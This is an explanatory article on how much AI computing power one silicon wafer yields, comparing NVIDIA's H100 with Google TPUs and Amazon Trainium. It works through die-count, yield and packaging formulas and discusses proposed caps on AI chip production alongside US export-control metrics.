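# Compute per wafer: custom AI chips compared with GPUs, and what a wafer cap would change

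## Wafers, AI chips and the idea of a production cap

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of training and running artificial-intelligence models. It starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Some accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), programmable parallel processors that NVIDIA and AMD sell to many buyers. Others are custom AI ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), which a company such as Google or Amazon designs only for AI work and mostly for its own data centres. A blank wafer can become either kind, and how much computing power it yields depends on the design. That matters for a legal limit on the production of AI chips, which some researchers worried about the risks of AI have proposed.

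### The arithmetic

A neural network, the type of program behind current AI models, consists mostly of numbers called weights, arranged in large tables, or matrices. To process text, the computer converts it into another matrix and multiplies that by the weights, layer after layer. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, so multiplying an m × n matrix by an n × p matrix takes m × n × p multiplications and about as many additions. In training, the computer runs through the network forwards and then backwards to work out how each weight should change, and the backward pass is also mostly matrix multiplication.

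One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, a 2022 chip, would need about a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP and two years for one of 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran at half their peak speed. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

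A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles throughput, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. An H100 reaches 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit format and about twice that in an 8-bit one. Analysts often measure other chips in H100-equivalents, calculated as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. Scher and colleagues use 16-bit speed instead, which gives the same answer for any chip whose speed, like the H100's, doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit.

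### From wafer to accelerator

Most chip designers don't own factories. They send their designs to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), whose factories, called fabs, build the circuits on a wafer layer by layer. The hardest step is lithography. A machine projects a pattern from a plate called a reticle onto a small field of the wafer, then repeats this field by field until copies of the circuit cover the wafer. The fab or a partner then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies.

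The field of a current lithography machine measures 26 mm by 33 mm, so a die cannot normally exceed 858 mm², the reticle limit. The H100's die, at 814 mm², is close to it. Cerebras, a US company, avoids this limit by running wires across the borders between fields and keeping nearly the whole wafer as one chip. A wafer has an area of roughly 70,700 mm², about 82 times the reticle limit, but it yields fewer than 82 dies of that size because rectangular dies cannot fill a round wafer and defects spoil some of those that fit. A large die is more likely to contain a defect than a small one.

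The amount of circuitry that fits on a die depends on the process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's N7, N5 and N3 families are successive nodes, each fitting more transistors into a square millimetre than the last. The numbers in their names no longer refer to a physical length. An N3 chip may outperform an N5 chip because it is better designed or because its designers had more transistors to work with, so a fair comparison of designs has to use chips made on the same node.

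Designers who want more silicon than one reticle field allows put several dies into one package. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100's, join two dies that are each near that size limit. AMD's MI300X stacks eight small compute dies, which hold the arithmetic units, on four I/O dies, which hold links, cache and memory control. TSMC makes the I/O dies on an older node. Anyone counting the silicon in such a product has to decide whether to include the I/O dies.

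The dies also need memory beside them, because arithmetic units sit idle when data arrives too slowly. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make and ship to TSMC. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI. TSMC then uses advanced packaging, mainly a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), to join the compute dies and memory into a package, which is the accelerator that customers buy. Compute per wafer is the peak speed of one accelerator multiplied by the number of good packages made from one wafer.

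Making an AI accelerator takes months. In estimating the industry's use of components, Epoch AI assumes a lag of 12 weeks for logic wafers (those that carry the processor dies) and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. At the end of September 2025, some Blackwell chips had already used logic wafers but had no memory or packaging yet. Inspectors would therefore see production coming sooner by counting wafers than by counting finished accelerators.

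Logic wafers, CoWoS capacity and HBM are the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production, and Epoch AI judges that all three have been in tight supply since 2023. HBM was perhaps the tightest in late 2025. A limit on logic wafers would therefore change little unless regulators set it below the number that the available memory and packaging can support. Memory chips are also made on wafers, and the industry counts CoWoS capacity in wafers too, so "wafer cap" below means only a limit on the logic wafers that may become AI accelerators in a given period.

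### GPUs and custom chips

NVIDIA's GPUs descend from graphics chips. Drawing an image requires the same calculation for millions of pixels, so the company built processors with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Programmers later found other uses for them. The designers of a custom AI ASIC start instead with the matrix multiplications of neural networks and add only what those require. The best-known of these chips are Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) and Amazon's Trainium.

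GPUs and custom AI chips have become more alike. NVIDIA has put dedicated matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, into its data-centre GPUs since the V100 of 2017, and AMD has equivalents in its Instinct line. These units supply nearly all of the peak speed that the companies quote for AI work. A TPU has programmable vector units as well as a matrix multiplier. The vector units handle the steps between multiplications, such as rescaling the numbers or passing them through a non-linear function. Trainium combines matrix and vector engines in a similar way. The commercial distinction has also weakened, since outside customers can rent TPUs through Google's cloud service and Trainium chips through Amazon's.

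The remaining difference is purpose. NVIDIA and AMD have to satisfy buyers with varied needs, some of whom run scientific simulations in 64-bit arithmetic, while Google and Amazon know most of their workloads in advance and can leave out whatever those workloads do not use. This plausibly lets Google and Amazon get more AI arithmetic from the same area of silicon, but that has to be measured rather than inferred from a chip's category.

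The main designers are NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD, along with Huawei in China. Epoch AI estimates that together they had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. NVIDIA accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing power. Google's TPUs had the second-largest volume. Google works with Broadcom, a US chip company that ships finished TPUs. TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips, but Huawei now relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Huawei made roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

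Further up the supply chain, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the newest nodes require. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Every proposal to control production relies in practice on this concentration, which would leave a regulator with few sites to monitor.

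### Proposals to cap production

No government currently limits how many wafers may become AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight plans for international agreements on advanced AI and found that two would cap chip production and six would track it. They consider tracking feasible because the supply chain is concentrated, and a complete halt to new chips workable as a last resort. They also think covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today.

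One of the two plans is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and place all sizeable clusters of AI chips under inspection. Its sixth article would let an Executive Council, at first the United States and China, limit "total annual production of AI chips". The limits should leave room to replace ageing chips and for modest expansion in approved uses. They are meant to prevent a stockpile that would let a country leave the treaty and quickly build a dangerous system.

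The draft gives no figure or unit for the cap. Regulators could read "production" as a number of chips, a number of wafers or an amount of computing power. The rest of the text suggests computing power, because a cluster is subject to inspection if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues argue that operations per second matter more than a chip's other specifications. Their definition of AI chips includes both GPUs and TPUs, so a custom chip would not be exempt. They concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, though they think inspectors could recognise current ones by their large HBM and matrix units. If monitoring proved infeasible, their alternative would be to ban all new AI chips. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

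*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit. It proposes quotas on how many high-performance chips, "such as GPUs, TPUs, and ASICs", manufacturers may make. Governments would agree on what counts as high-performance, by compute density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results, and divide the quotas among their manufacturers. The plan is modelled partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled substances and partly on OPEC's coordination of oil output. Wafer records would be used only to check compliance. Chipmakers would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with factory output and shipping records.

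Other sources mention a production cap only briefly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists, among possible measures, fab inspections to confirm that a plant makes no more than a maximum number of chips. It also lists restricting the supply of silicon wafers to certain actors, which is a way to deny them chips altogether and sets no quota for anyone else. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence until 2040, also covers consumer hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan might need a tradable quota on consumer chips if their output headed for about twice current levels, unless manufacturers redesigned the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

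Among existing laws, export rules come closest to a production cap. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US regulation caps the number of chips of each advanced AI product that may be sold to China, though it does not limit total production. The licensing policy for NVIDIA's H200 also requires a showing that the exports will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers. Testing that claim requires converting chip counts into wafers, packaging and memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists as one use for its estimates. So even without a wafer cap, regulators already have a reason to ask how much silicon an accelerator uses.

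### What a wafer cap would leave open

None of these proposals sets its quota in wafers. A wafer quota would have some appeal because inspectors would need to watch only a few fabs and could count wafers without trusting designers' claims about what the finished chips can do. They would still have to tell AI wafers from wafers of the phone and laptop processors that TSMC makes on the same nodes.

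The unit in which a cap is set determines what it limits. Google's recent output shows that chip numbers and computing power can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65%, to some 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average TPU shipped became about a fifth more powerful in three months as the mix moved to newer models, an increase that a cap on the number of chips would not have limited.

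A quota in wafers would stop designers from getting round the limit by building larger accelerators, because each one would use up more of the allowance. Designers could still increase the compute they get from each wafer. Suppose, with invented figures, that regulators allow 100,000 wafers a year. If all of them go to a design that yields 60 H100-equivalents per wafer, the world gains 6 million H100-equivalents that year. If they go to a design that yields 90, it gains 9 million, although inspectors would count the same number of wafers.

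About 40% of past growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training runs, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *How AI Chips Are Made*. A wafer cap would directly limit only the number of chips, so developers could still improve chips and lengthen training runs.

How much a wafer cap would restrain AI training therefore depends on how far the chip families differ in compute per wafer, and on whether designers and buyers would move towards those with more. The differences are hard to establish because companies publish peak speeds but often withhold die areas and rarely disclose yields. Epoch AI has to infer dies per wafer, yields and packages per CoWoS wafer from public specifications and analysts' reports, and gives its results as ranges. Its annual totals agree with several independent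 industry estimates, which provides some support for the totals, but errors in the figures for individual chips could still cancel out.

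## How to calculate compute per wafer

How many accelerators a wafer yields depends on how many dies fit on it, how many of those dies work, and how many survive packaging. For an accelerator with n identical compute dies, the whole calculation is:

compute per wafer = F × G × Yd × Yp ÷ n

F is the accelerator's peak speed in FLOP/s. G is the number of gross dies, the complete dies on the wafer, working or not. Yd is the die yield, the share of gross dies that pass testing. Yp is the packaging yield, the share of packages that work once the dies and memory are joined. Designers publish F, and G can be calculated from the die area, but outsiders have to estimate both yields.

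Epoch AI uses the same relation in reverse, dividing the number of chips a designer shipped by the good packages per wafer to get the number of wafers used. An inspector who knew the wafer count could multiply it by the good packages per wafer to estimate how many accelerators to expect.

### Choosing the number format

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, so the two need to be reported together. Google rates Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, at 4.6 PFLOP/s (petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. Ironwood has no native FP4, meaning it lacks circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood*. Storing a model in 4-bit numbers therefore saves memory but does not speed up the multiplications. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives 12.6 PFLOP/s for the TPU 8t, one of Ironwood's two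 successors, but in FP4.

The TPU 8t is 2.7 times as fast as Ironwood (12.6 versus 4.6 PFLOP/s) only for 4-bit work. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that native FP4 doubles the throughput of the TPU 8t's matrix units, so the chip should reach about 6.3 PFLOP/s in FP8, or 1.4 times Ironwood's speed.

These two chips rank in the same order in both formats, but some other pairs would not. For example, a hypothetical accelerator that reached 4.2 PFLOP/s in FP8 and 8.4 in FP4 would be 9% slower than Ironwood in FP8 and 83% faster in FP4. The choice of format matters in practice when comparing Ironwood with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which, unlike Ironwood, have native FP4. SemiAnalysis currently compares them in FP8.

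The right number format is the one the work will use. Developers have mostly trained models in 16-bit and 8-bit formats and used 4-bit formats to run finished models, though Google has now added FP4 to the TPU 8t, which it designed for large-scale pre-training. FP8 is the most convenient common basis for comparing chips, partly because H100-equivalents are already calculated from 8-bit speed. Epoch AI cautions that conversions to H100-equivalents are approximate because chips also differ in memory and software. It considers them most accurate for training, which is usually limited more by arithmetic speed than by memory bandwidth.

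The figure should also exclude the speedup from sparsity. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, but this applies only when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which lets the tensor cores skip those multiplications. Weights in ordinary training do not follow this pattern. For dense matrices, in which any entry may be non-zero, the figure is half as large, at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, or 1.98 PFLOP/s.

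### Choosing which silicon to count

The H100 has only one logic die to count. For a chip such as AMD's MI300X, which also has I/O dies made on an older node, the result depends on which dies you count.

Counting only the compute dies shows how much arithmetic a designer gets from the newest silicon. It favours designs that move cache and links onto other dies, because in a chip like the H100 those circuits take up area on its only die. Counting every die on an advanced node removes this advantage, but it adds up silicon from nodes that differ in price and scarcity. It also requires a definition of "advanced", and definitions vary. Epoch AI counts only wafers from the 3 nm and 5 nm generations in its supply estimates, while US export controls include much older processes.

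For a wafer cap, the relevant area is the die area the cap would cover. If regulators limited only N5 and N3 wafers, I/O dies on an older node would use none of the quota. If they limited everything from the 16 nm generation onwards, those dies would count in full, and a package with large I/O dies would have much lower compute per wafer.

### Performance density in US export controls

US export controls contain an official measure of compute per area, which they call performance density. The definition that the Federal Register (2025), the US government's journal of rules, printed in January 2025 begins with a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

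TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. TPP is the peak speed in trillions of FLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the format. It must be calculated from the speed for dense matrices, and if a chip's formats give different TPP values, the highest applies.

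Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the number format makes speeds in different formats mostly comparable. The H100 scores about 15,800 with either its 16-bit speed (989 × 16) or its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8). The TPU 8t scores about 50,400 from its FP4 speed and Ironwood about 36,800 from its FP8 speed, a ratio of 1.4, which matches the FP8 comparison.

Performance density divides this score by an area:

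performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area, in square millimetres, includes every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. TSMC introduced them with its 16 nm generation. An I/O die on N7 therefore counts in the same way as a compute die on N3. Memory dies do not count. The H100's performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

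A data-centre chip falls into the strictest category in the Federal Register text if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. A second category covers weaker combinations, such as a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92. The density test applies to small chips that a buyer could combine. A 200 mm² die with a TPP of 2,000 would be well under the 4,800 threshold, but its density would be 10. Eight of them would match the TPP of an H100.

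The Commerce Department has since based other rules on TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of some exports to China if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, and it refers to the January 2025 definition. In November 2026 the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added licence requirements for more countries and for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also changed the evidence that fabs and packagers need to show that a chip falls outside the controls. The threshold for data centres is 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which takes the conversion from TechCrunch. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, in line with the calculation above.

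Performance density is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't account for what happens between a die's layout and a finished accelerator. An H100 delivers 1,979 trillion FLOP/s from 814 mm², or 2.43 trillion per square millimetre. Multiplying that by the wafer's full 70,700 mm² gives 172 PFLOP/s, but the real figure is less than half of this. A density threshold also gives designers the opposite incentive from a wafer cap, because a company can bring a chip under the threshold by making the die larger for the same speed, which wastes silicon that a wafer cap would make scarce.

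### Estimating gross dies per wafer

The usual formula for gross dies is:

G ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the usable diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, which would be the number of dies if they could tile a circle perfectly. The second term subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. It divides the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die, assuming that the edge spoils about one die per diagonal's length.

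The usable diameter is less than 300 mm because fabs cannot make reliable circuits up to the rim. Epoch AI assumes a loss of 3 mm at the edge, which leaves d = 294 mm. For the H100's 814 mm², the left-hand term is 83.4 and the correction is 22.9, so G is 60.5, or 60 whole dies. Without the edge loss, the count would be 63.

The correction matters more for larger dies. It removes 27% of the dies at 814 mm² but only 14% at 200 mm², which is one reason small dies make better use of a wafer.

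The formula also somewhat underestimates the count for large dies. A rectangle of 26 mm by 31.3 mm has the H100's area, and a regular grid of these rectangles fits 62 to 67 whole dies in a circle 294 mm in diameter, before allowing for the narrow saw lanes between them. Within that range, the count for symmetrical placements depends on whether the wafer's centre falls inside a die or on a border between dies. The formula gives 60, so a fab that optimises its layout may fit about 10% more. The formula is still better for comparing chips whose exact dimensions are unknown.

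### Die yield and salvage

Dust particles and small errors in fabrication leave defects on every wafer. If they fall at random with a density of D per square centimetre, the share of dies with area A that escape them altogether is:

Yd = e^(−A × D)

If D is assumed to be 0.1 for illustration, about 44% of H100-sized dies would have no defects. Real defects tend to cluster, so more dies are defect-free than this formula predicts. Murphy's model, a common alternative that allows for uneven defect density, gives 47%.

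Yet a defective die can often still be sold, because an AI chip consists largely of copies of the same processor block and the maker can switch off faulty copies. NVIDIA's full design for the H100's die has 144 of these blocks, but the H100 has at most 132 enabled, so up to 12 can be faulty. With this practice, called salvage or binning, only some defects make a die unusable, such as those in the circuits that connect the blocks.

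Suppose, again for illustration, that the repeated blocks take up half the die and that a defect anywhere in the other half ruins it. The area where a defect is fatal is then 4.07 cm² instead of 8.14, and the yield rises from 44% to 67%. However, NVIDIA leaves 12 blocks idle even on perfect dies, so an H100 reaches 1.98 PFLOP/s instead of the roughly 2.16 it would reach with all 144 running. On these assumptions, salvage still gives nearly 40% more compute per wafer.

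The peak speed and the yield have to describe the same product. The published 1.98 PFLOP/s already reflects the disabled blocks, so it goes with the higher yield, which includes salvaged dies. Combining that yield with the speed of the full die would overstate the compute by 9%. Makers may also sell dies with more faults as slower models, in which case the wafer's compute is the total for all the versions cut from it.

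Epoch AI estimates die yields at advanced nodes at 50–85%, with lower yields for larger dies. Yields also improve as a fab gains experience with a node. To account for the uncertainty, Epoch AI gives each input low, middle and high estimates, then runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges.

### Packaging yield

A die that passes its tests can still be lost in packaging. When CoWoS assembly fails, the maker scraps the logic die and usually the memory too. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of packages succeed with CoWoS-S, the mature version, which TSMC uses for the H100's generation of GPUs, AMD's chips, TPUs and Trainium. Blackwell GPUs need the newer CoWoS-L. Its yield was lower at first, and Epoch AI still assumes it is somewhat lower than that of CoWoS-S, although NVIDIA and TSMC had fixed the main fault by late 2024.

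The formula at the start of this section divides by n because a package with several compute dies uses up several from the wafer. If the package combines dies of different sizes, the easier route is to work out what fraction of a wafer each accelerator needs:

wafers per accelerator = (n₁ ÷ (G₁ × Y₁) + n₂ ÷ (G₂ × Y₂) + …) ÷ Yp

Each term in the sum stands for one type of die, with its own number per package, gross dies per wafer and yield. Compute per wafer is the accelerator's peak speed divided by this sum.

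Compute per wafer depends heavily on which dies are counted. A hypothetical accelerator has one 600 mm² compute die and two 200 mm² I/O dies, with yields of 75% for the compute die, 90% for the I/O dies and 97% for packaging. A wafer holds 86 of the compute dies or 293 of the I/O dies. If only compute dies count, one wafer supplies about 63 accelerators. If the I/O dies count as well, it supplies about 42. Each accelerator's speed is the same in both cases, so counting the I/O dies lowers compute per wafer by a third.

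### The H100 worked through

NVIDIA published the 814 mm² area of the H100's die, which removes one source of error. The calculation still assumes a 3 mm edge loss, a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%. The die yield is near the middle of Epoch AI's range. The die's large size is a reason to assume a lower yield, while salvage and several years of production on the N5 family are reasons to assume a higher one.

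| Stage | Dies or packages per wafer | PFLOP/s (FP8, dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer area divided by die area | 86.8 | 172 |
| Whole dies, after edge loss | 60 | 119 |
| Dies that pass testing (70%) | 42 | 83 |
| Working packages (97%) | 40.7 | 81 |

One wafer thus yields about 40 H100s, with a combined speed of about 80 PFLOP/s. Less than half of the wafer's area ends up in a working product.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

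| Change | Working packages | PFLOP/s (FP8, dense) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 81 |
| Die yield 50% | 29.1 | 58 |
| Die yield 85% | 49.5 | 98 |
| Packaging yield 95% | 39.9 | 79 |
| Packaging yield 99% | 41.6 | 82 |
| No edge loss (63 gross dies) | 42.8 | 85 |
| Best grid layout (67 gross dies) | 45.5 | 90 |
| Die area 10% smaller (68 gross dies) | 46.2 | 91 |

Die yield affects the result far more than any other assumption. Varying it over Epoch AI's range moves the result from 58 to 98 PFLOP/s, while varying the packaging yield changes it by about 2% either way. If every assumption errs in the same direction, the result could be as low as 56 or as high as 112 PFLOP/s.

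The H100's die area is known, but changing it shows how much the result could be off for chips whose area is only an estimate. A 10% error in area changes the result by slightly more than 10%, because a smaller die also wastes less of the wafer's edge. In reality, a smaller die would also have a higher yield.

Comparisons between chips are more reliable than the absolute figures. If two chips have dies of similar size on the same node, an error in the assumed yield raises or lowers both results by about the same proportion, so the ratio between them hardly changes. The ratio is less reliable when the dies differ greatly in size or when one design tolerates faults much better than the other.

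The same calculation can convert a number of chips into a number of wafers. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. The H200 uses the same die as the H100 with more memory. At 40.7 working packages per wafer, the stock is equivalent to about 17,000 wafers. Across the range of die yields, the estimate runs from 14,000 to 24,000. An inspector without the fab's yield data could check a count of chips against a count of wafers only to roughly that precision.

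### Common errors

Mixing number formats is the easiest mistake to make, because each company tends to advertise the format in which its newest chip looks best. The TPU 8t's 12.6 PFLOP/s in FP4 is 6.4 times the H100's FP8 figure, but the ratio is only about 3.2 when both chips are measured in FP8. Using sparse figures also doubles the result. With the sparse figure of 3,958 trillion FLOP/s from NVIDIA's data sheet, a wafer of H100s would appear to yield 161 PFLOP/s.

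Some calculations mistakenly use the area of the package instead of the area of the die. The H100's package has room for six stacks of HBM around the logic die, and Epoch AI allows 11 mm by 11 mm for each stack. The die and the stacks together cover about 1,540 mm². With that area, the formula for gross dies gives 27 per wafer instead of 60. The 27 is a rough estimate of how many H100s fit on a CoWoS wafer, not a logic wafer. Published statistics on the two kinds of wafer are easy to confuse. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, and its other figures imply somewhat under 300,000 logic wafers.

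Ironwood's 4.6 PFLOP/s is the speed of the whole chip, which has two compute dies. Software treats the dies as two separate devices, according to SemiAnalysis. Assigning the full speed to each device, or forgetting to divide the number of compute dies per wafer by two, would double the calculated compute per wafer.

Comparisons across process nodes can mislead even when every number is correct, because the newer node may account for the difference. TSMC makes the H100 on a process called 4N, which sounds like a generation between N5 and N3, but Epoch AI counts it in the N5 family, so the proper comparison is with N5 chips. A cap that counted every wafer alike would ignore the difference between nodes, which wafer prices reflect. Epoch AI's middle estimates are $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and $17,500 for a 5 nm one.

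## Figures for Google TPU, AWS Trainium and other custom chips

The speeds below are firm, but most of the per-wafer results are ranges or minimums because Google and Amazon seldom disclose die areas. A die can be no larger than the 858 mm² reticle limit, so a wafer holds at least 56 compute dies, and the minimums use that number. To keep the chips comparable, every result assumes a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%, as in the H100 calculation.

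### Peak speeds

All speeds in this table are in PFLOP/s for one accelerator, without sparsity.

| Chip | Year | Node | Compute dies | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 7 nm | 1 | 0.275 | none | none |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 5 nm (implied) | 1 | 0.459 | 0.459 | none |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 2024 | 5 nm | 1 | 0.918 | 0.918 | none |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2025 | 3 nm | 2 | 2.31 | 4.61 | none |
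| TPU 8t | 2026 | 2 nm (reported) | 1 (reported) | not given | about 6.3 | 12.6 |
| TPU 8i | 2026 | 2 nm (reported) | 2 | not given | about 5.05 | 10.1 |
| Trainium2 | 2024 | 5 nm | 2 (assumed) | not given | 1.3 | not given |
| Trainium3 | 2025 | 3 nm | 2 | not given | 2.52 | not given |

The TPU speeds up to Ironwood, except Trillium's, come from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), by Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and two colleagues, all at Google. Trillium's come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Google states only the FP4 speeds for the two eighth-generation chips, and the FP8 figures are half of those.

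Google lists the same speed in FP8 as in BF16 for the v5p and Trillium because their matrix units have no faster mode for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Ironwood is the first TPU with such a mode, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The older chips do run faster on 8-bit integers (INT8). The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025) gives 8,220 PFLOP/s in INT8 and 4,110 in BF16 for a full cluster of 8,960 v5p chips, or about 0.92 PFLOP/s per chip in INT8. One v5p is therefore 0.23 H100-equivalents in FP8 and 0.46 in INT8. Training relies on floating-point formats, so the lower figure is better for comparing training hardware.

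Jouppi and colleagues also report that the v4 and the v5p each have eight arrays of 128 × 128 multipliers, and that each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Dividing each chip's peak speed by its 262,144 operations per cycle gives a clock of 1.05 GHz for the v4 and 1.75 GHz for the v5p. The v5p's peak speed is two thirds higher because its clock is faster.

Epoch AI lists Trillium and Trainium2 as 5 nm chips and Ironwood as a 3 nm chip. Its wafer estimates begin in 2024, when Google was still producing the v5p, and cover only 5 nm and 3 nm wafers, which implies that the v5p is also a 5 nm chip. A quota limited to N5 and N3 wafers would not cover the older TPU v4 or, if the report of a 2 nm process is right, the newer TPU 8t and 8i.

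### Ironwood worked through

Ironwood's die area is still an outside estimate, although the chip has had more public scrutiny than any other recent custom chip. *Ironwood* (Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy, 2025), presented at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design, describes it as the first TPU with two compute dies. Each die holds one TensorCore, which contains the matrix and vector units, and two SparseCores, which handle lookups in large tables and some communication between chips. Google Cloud's page attributes the change to two dies partly to lower manufacturing costs. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) adds that the redesign freed Google from the reticle limit.

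The only direct estimate of the area comes from The Next Platform, which judged by eye from a photograph that the two compute dies together are "a little bit bigger than the reticle limit". If that means 5% bigger, the two dies cover about 900 mm², or 450 mm² each.

The memory stacks give a rough idea of the dies' dimensions. Ironwood has eight stacks, four on each side of the pair of dies, so each die has two stacks on either side. Each stack is 11 mm wide, so the die edge facing them is about 22 mm long. A reader's comment under The Next Platform's article says the dies are rectangles whose shorter edges face the memory. If so, each die measures at least 22 mm by 22 mm, or 484 mm², and the pair is at least 13% over the limit. With a longer edge of 25 mm, each die would be 550 mm². With one of 32 mm, close to the longest lithography allows, it would be about 700 mm².

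Larger dies cost more to make, so production cost also gives a check on die size, though a weaker one. Epoch AI estimates that an Ironwood costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Its 192 GB of memory accounts for about $2,880 at $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's range for memory prices. If a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000, a CoWoS wafer $12,000, and the circuit board and power parts $600 per chip, the total is about $4,560 with two 450 mm² dies and $5,120 with two 700 mm² dies. The middle of Epoch AI's range for production cost, $5,050, is closer to the total for the larger dies. This is not strong evidence, because a memory price $3 per gigabyte higher would add $576, about the difference between the two totals.

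The three areas lead to these results:

| Step | 450 mm² per die | 550 mm² per die | 700 mm² per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | 120 | 95 | 72 |
| Dies that pass testing (70%) | 84 | 66.5 | 50.4 |
| Pairs of dies | 42 | 33.3 | 25.2 |
| Working packages (97%) | 40.7 | 32.3 | 24.4 |
| PFLOP/s per wafer, FP8 | 188 | 149 | 113 |
| PFLOP/s per wafer, BF16 | 94 | 74 | 56 |
| TFLOP/s per mm², FP8 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

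A reasonable single estimate is about 150 PFLOP/s per wafer in FP8, but uncertainty in die area alone gives a range of 113 to 188. Including uncertainty in die yield widens the range to between 81 and 228. The low end assumes a 700 mm² die and Epoch AI's lowest yield of 50%, and the high end assumes a 450 mm² die and its highest yield of 85%.

The calculation simplifies by assuming the same yield for dies of every size. With the defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre assumed for the H100, 64% of 450 mm² dies would have no defects, compared with 42% of dies at the reticle limit. Google also repairs some faulty dies. Jouppi and colleagues report that each matrix unit in Ironwood has a spare row that can replace a defective one, as in memory chips. An array of 256 rows needs only one extra row, but the spare protects only against defects inside the matrix units. The calculation also assumes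 that the packager uses only dies that have passed testing. If the packager paired untested dies, both would have to work, and the yield would fall from 70% to 49%.

Besides the two compute dies, Ironwood's package has a separate chiplet for the circuits that drive the off-chip links, according to Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy's diagram. Google has not disclosed the chiplet's size or process node. If it were a 100 mm² die from the same wafers, with a yield of 90%, compute per wafer would fall by 6–7% in the two cases with smaller compute dies. The uncertainty in the area of the compute dies has a much larger effect.

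### TPU v4, v5p and Trillium

Google's 2023 paper on the TPU v4 gives a die size of less than 600 mm² on a 7 nm process. A wafer therefore yields at least 58 working chips, or 16 PFLOP/s in BF16.

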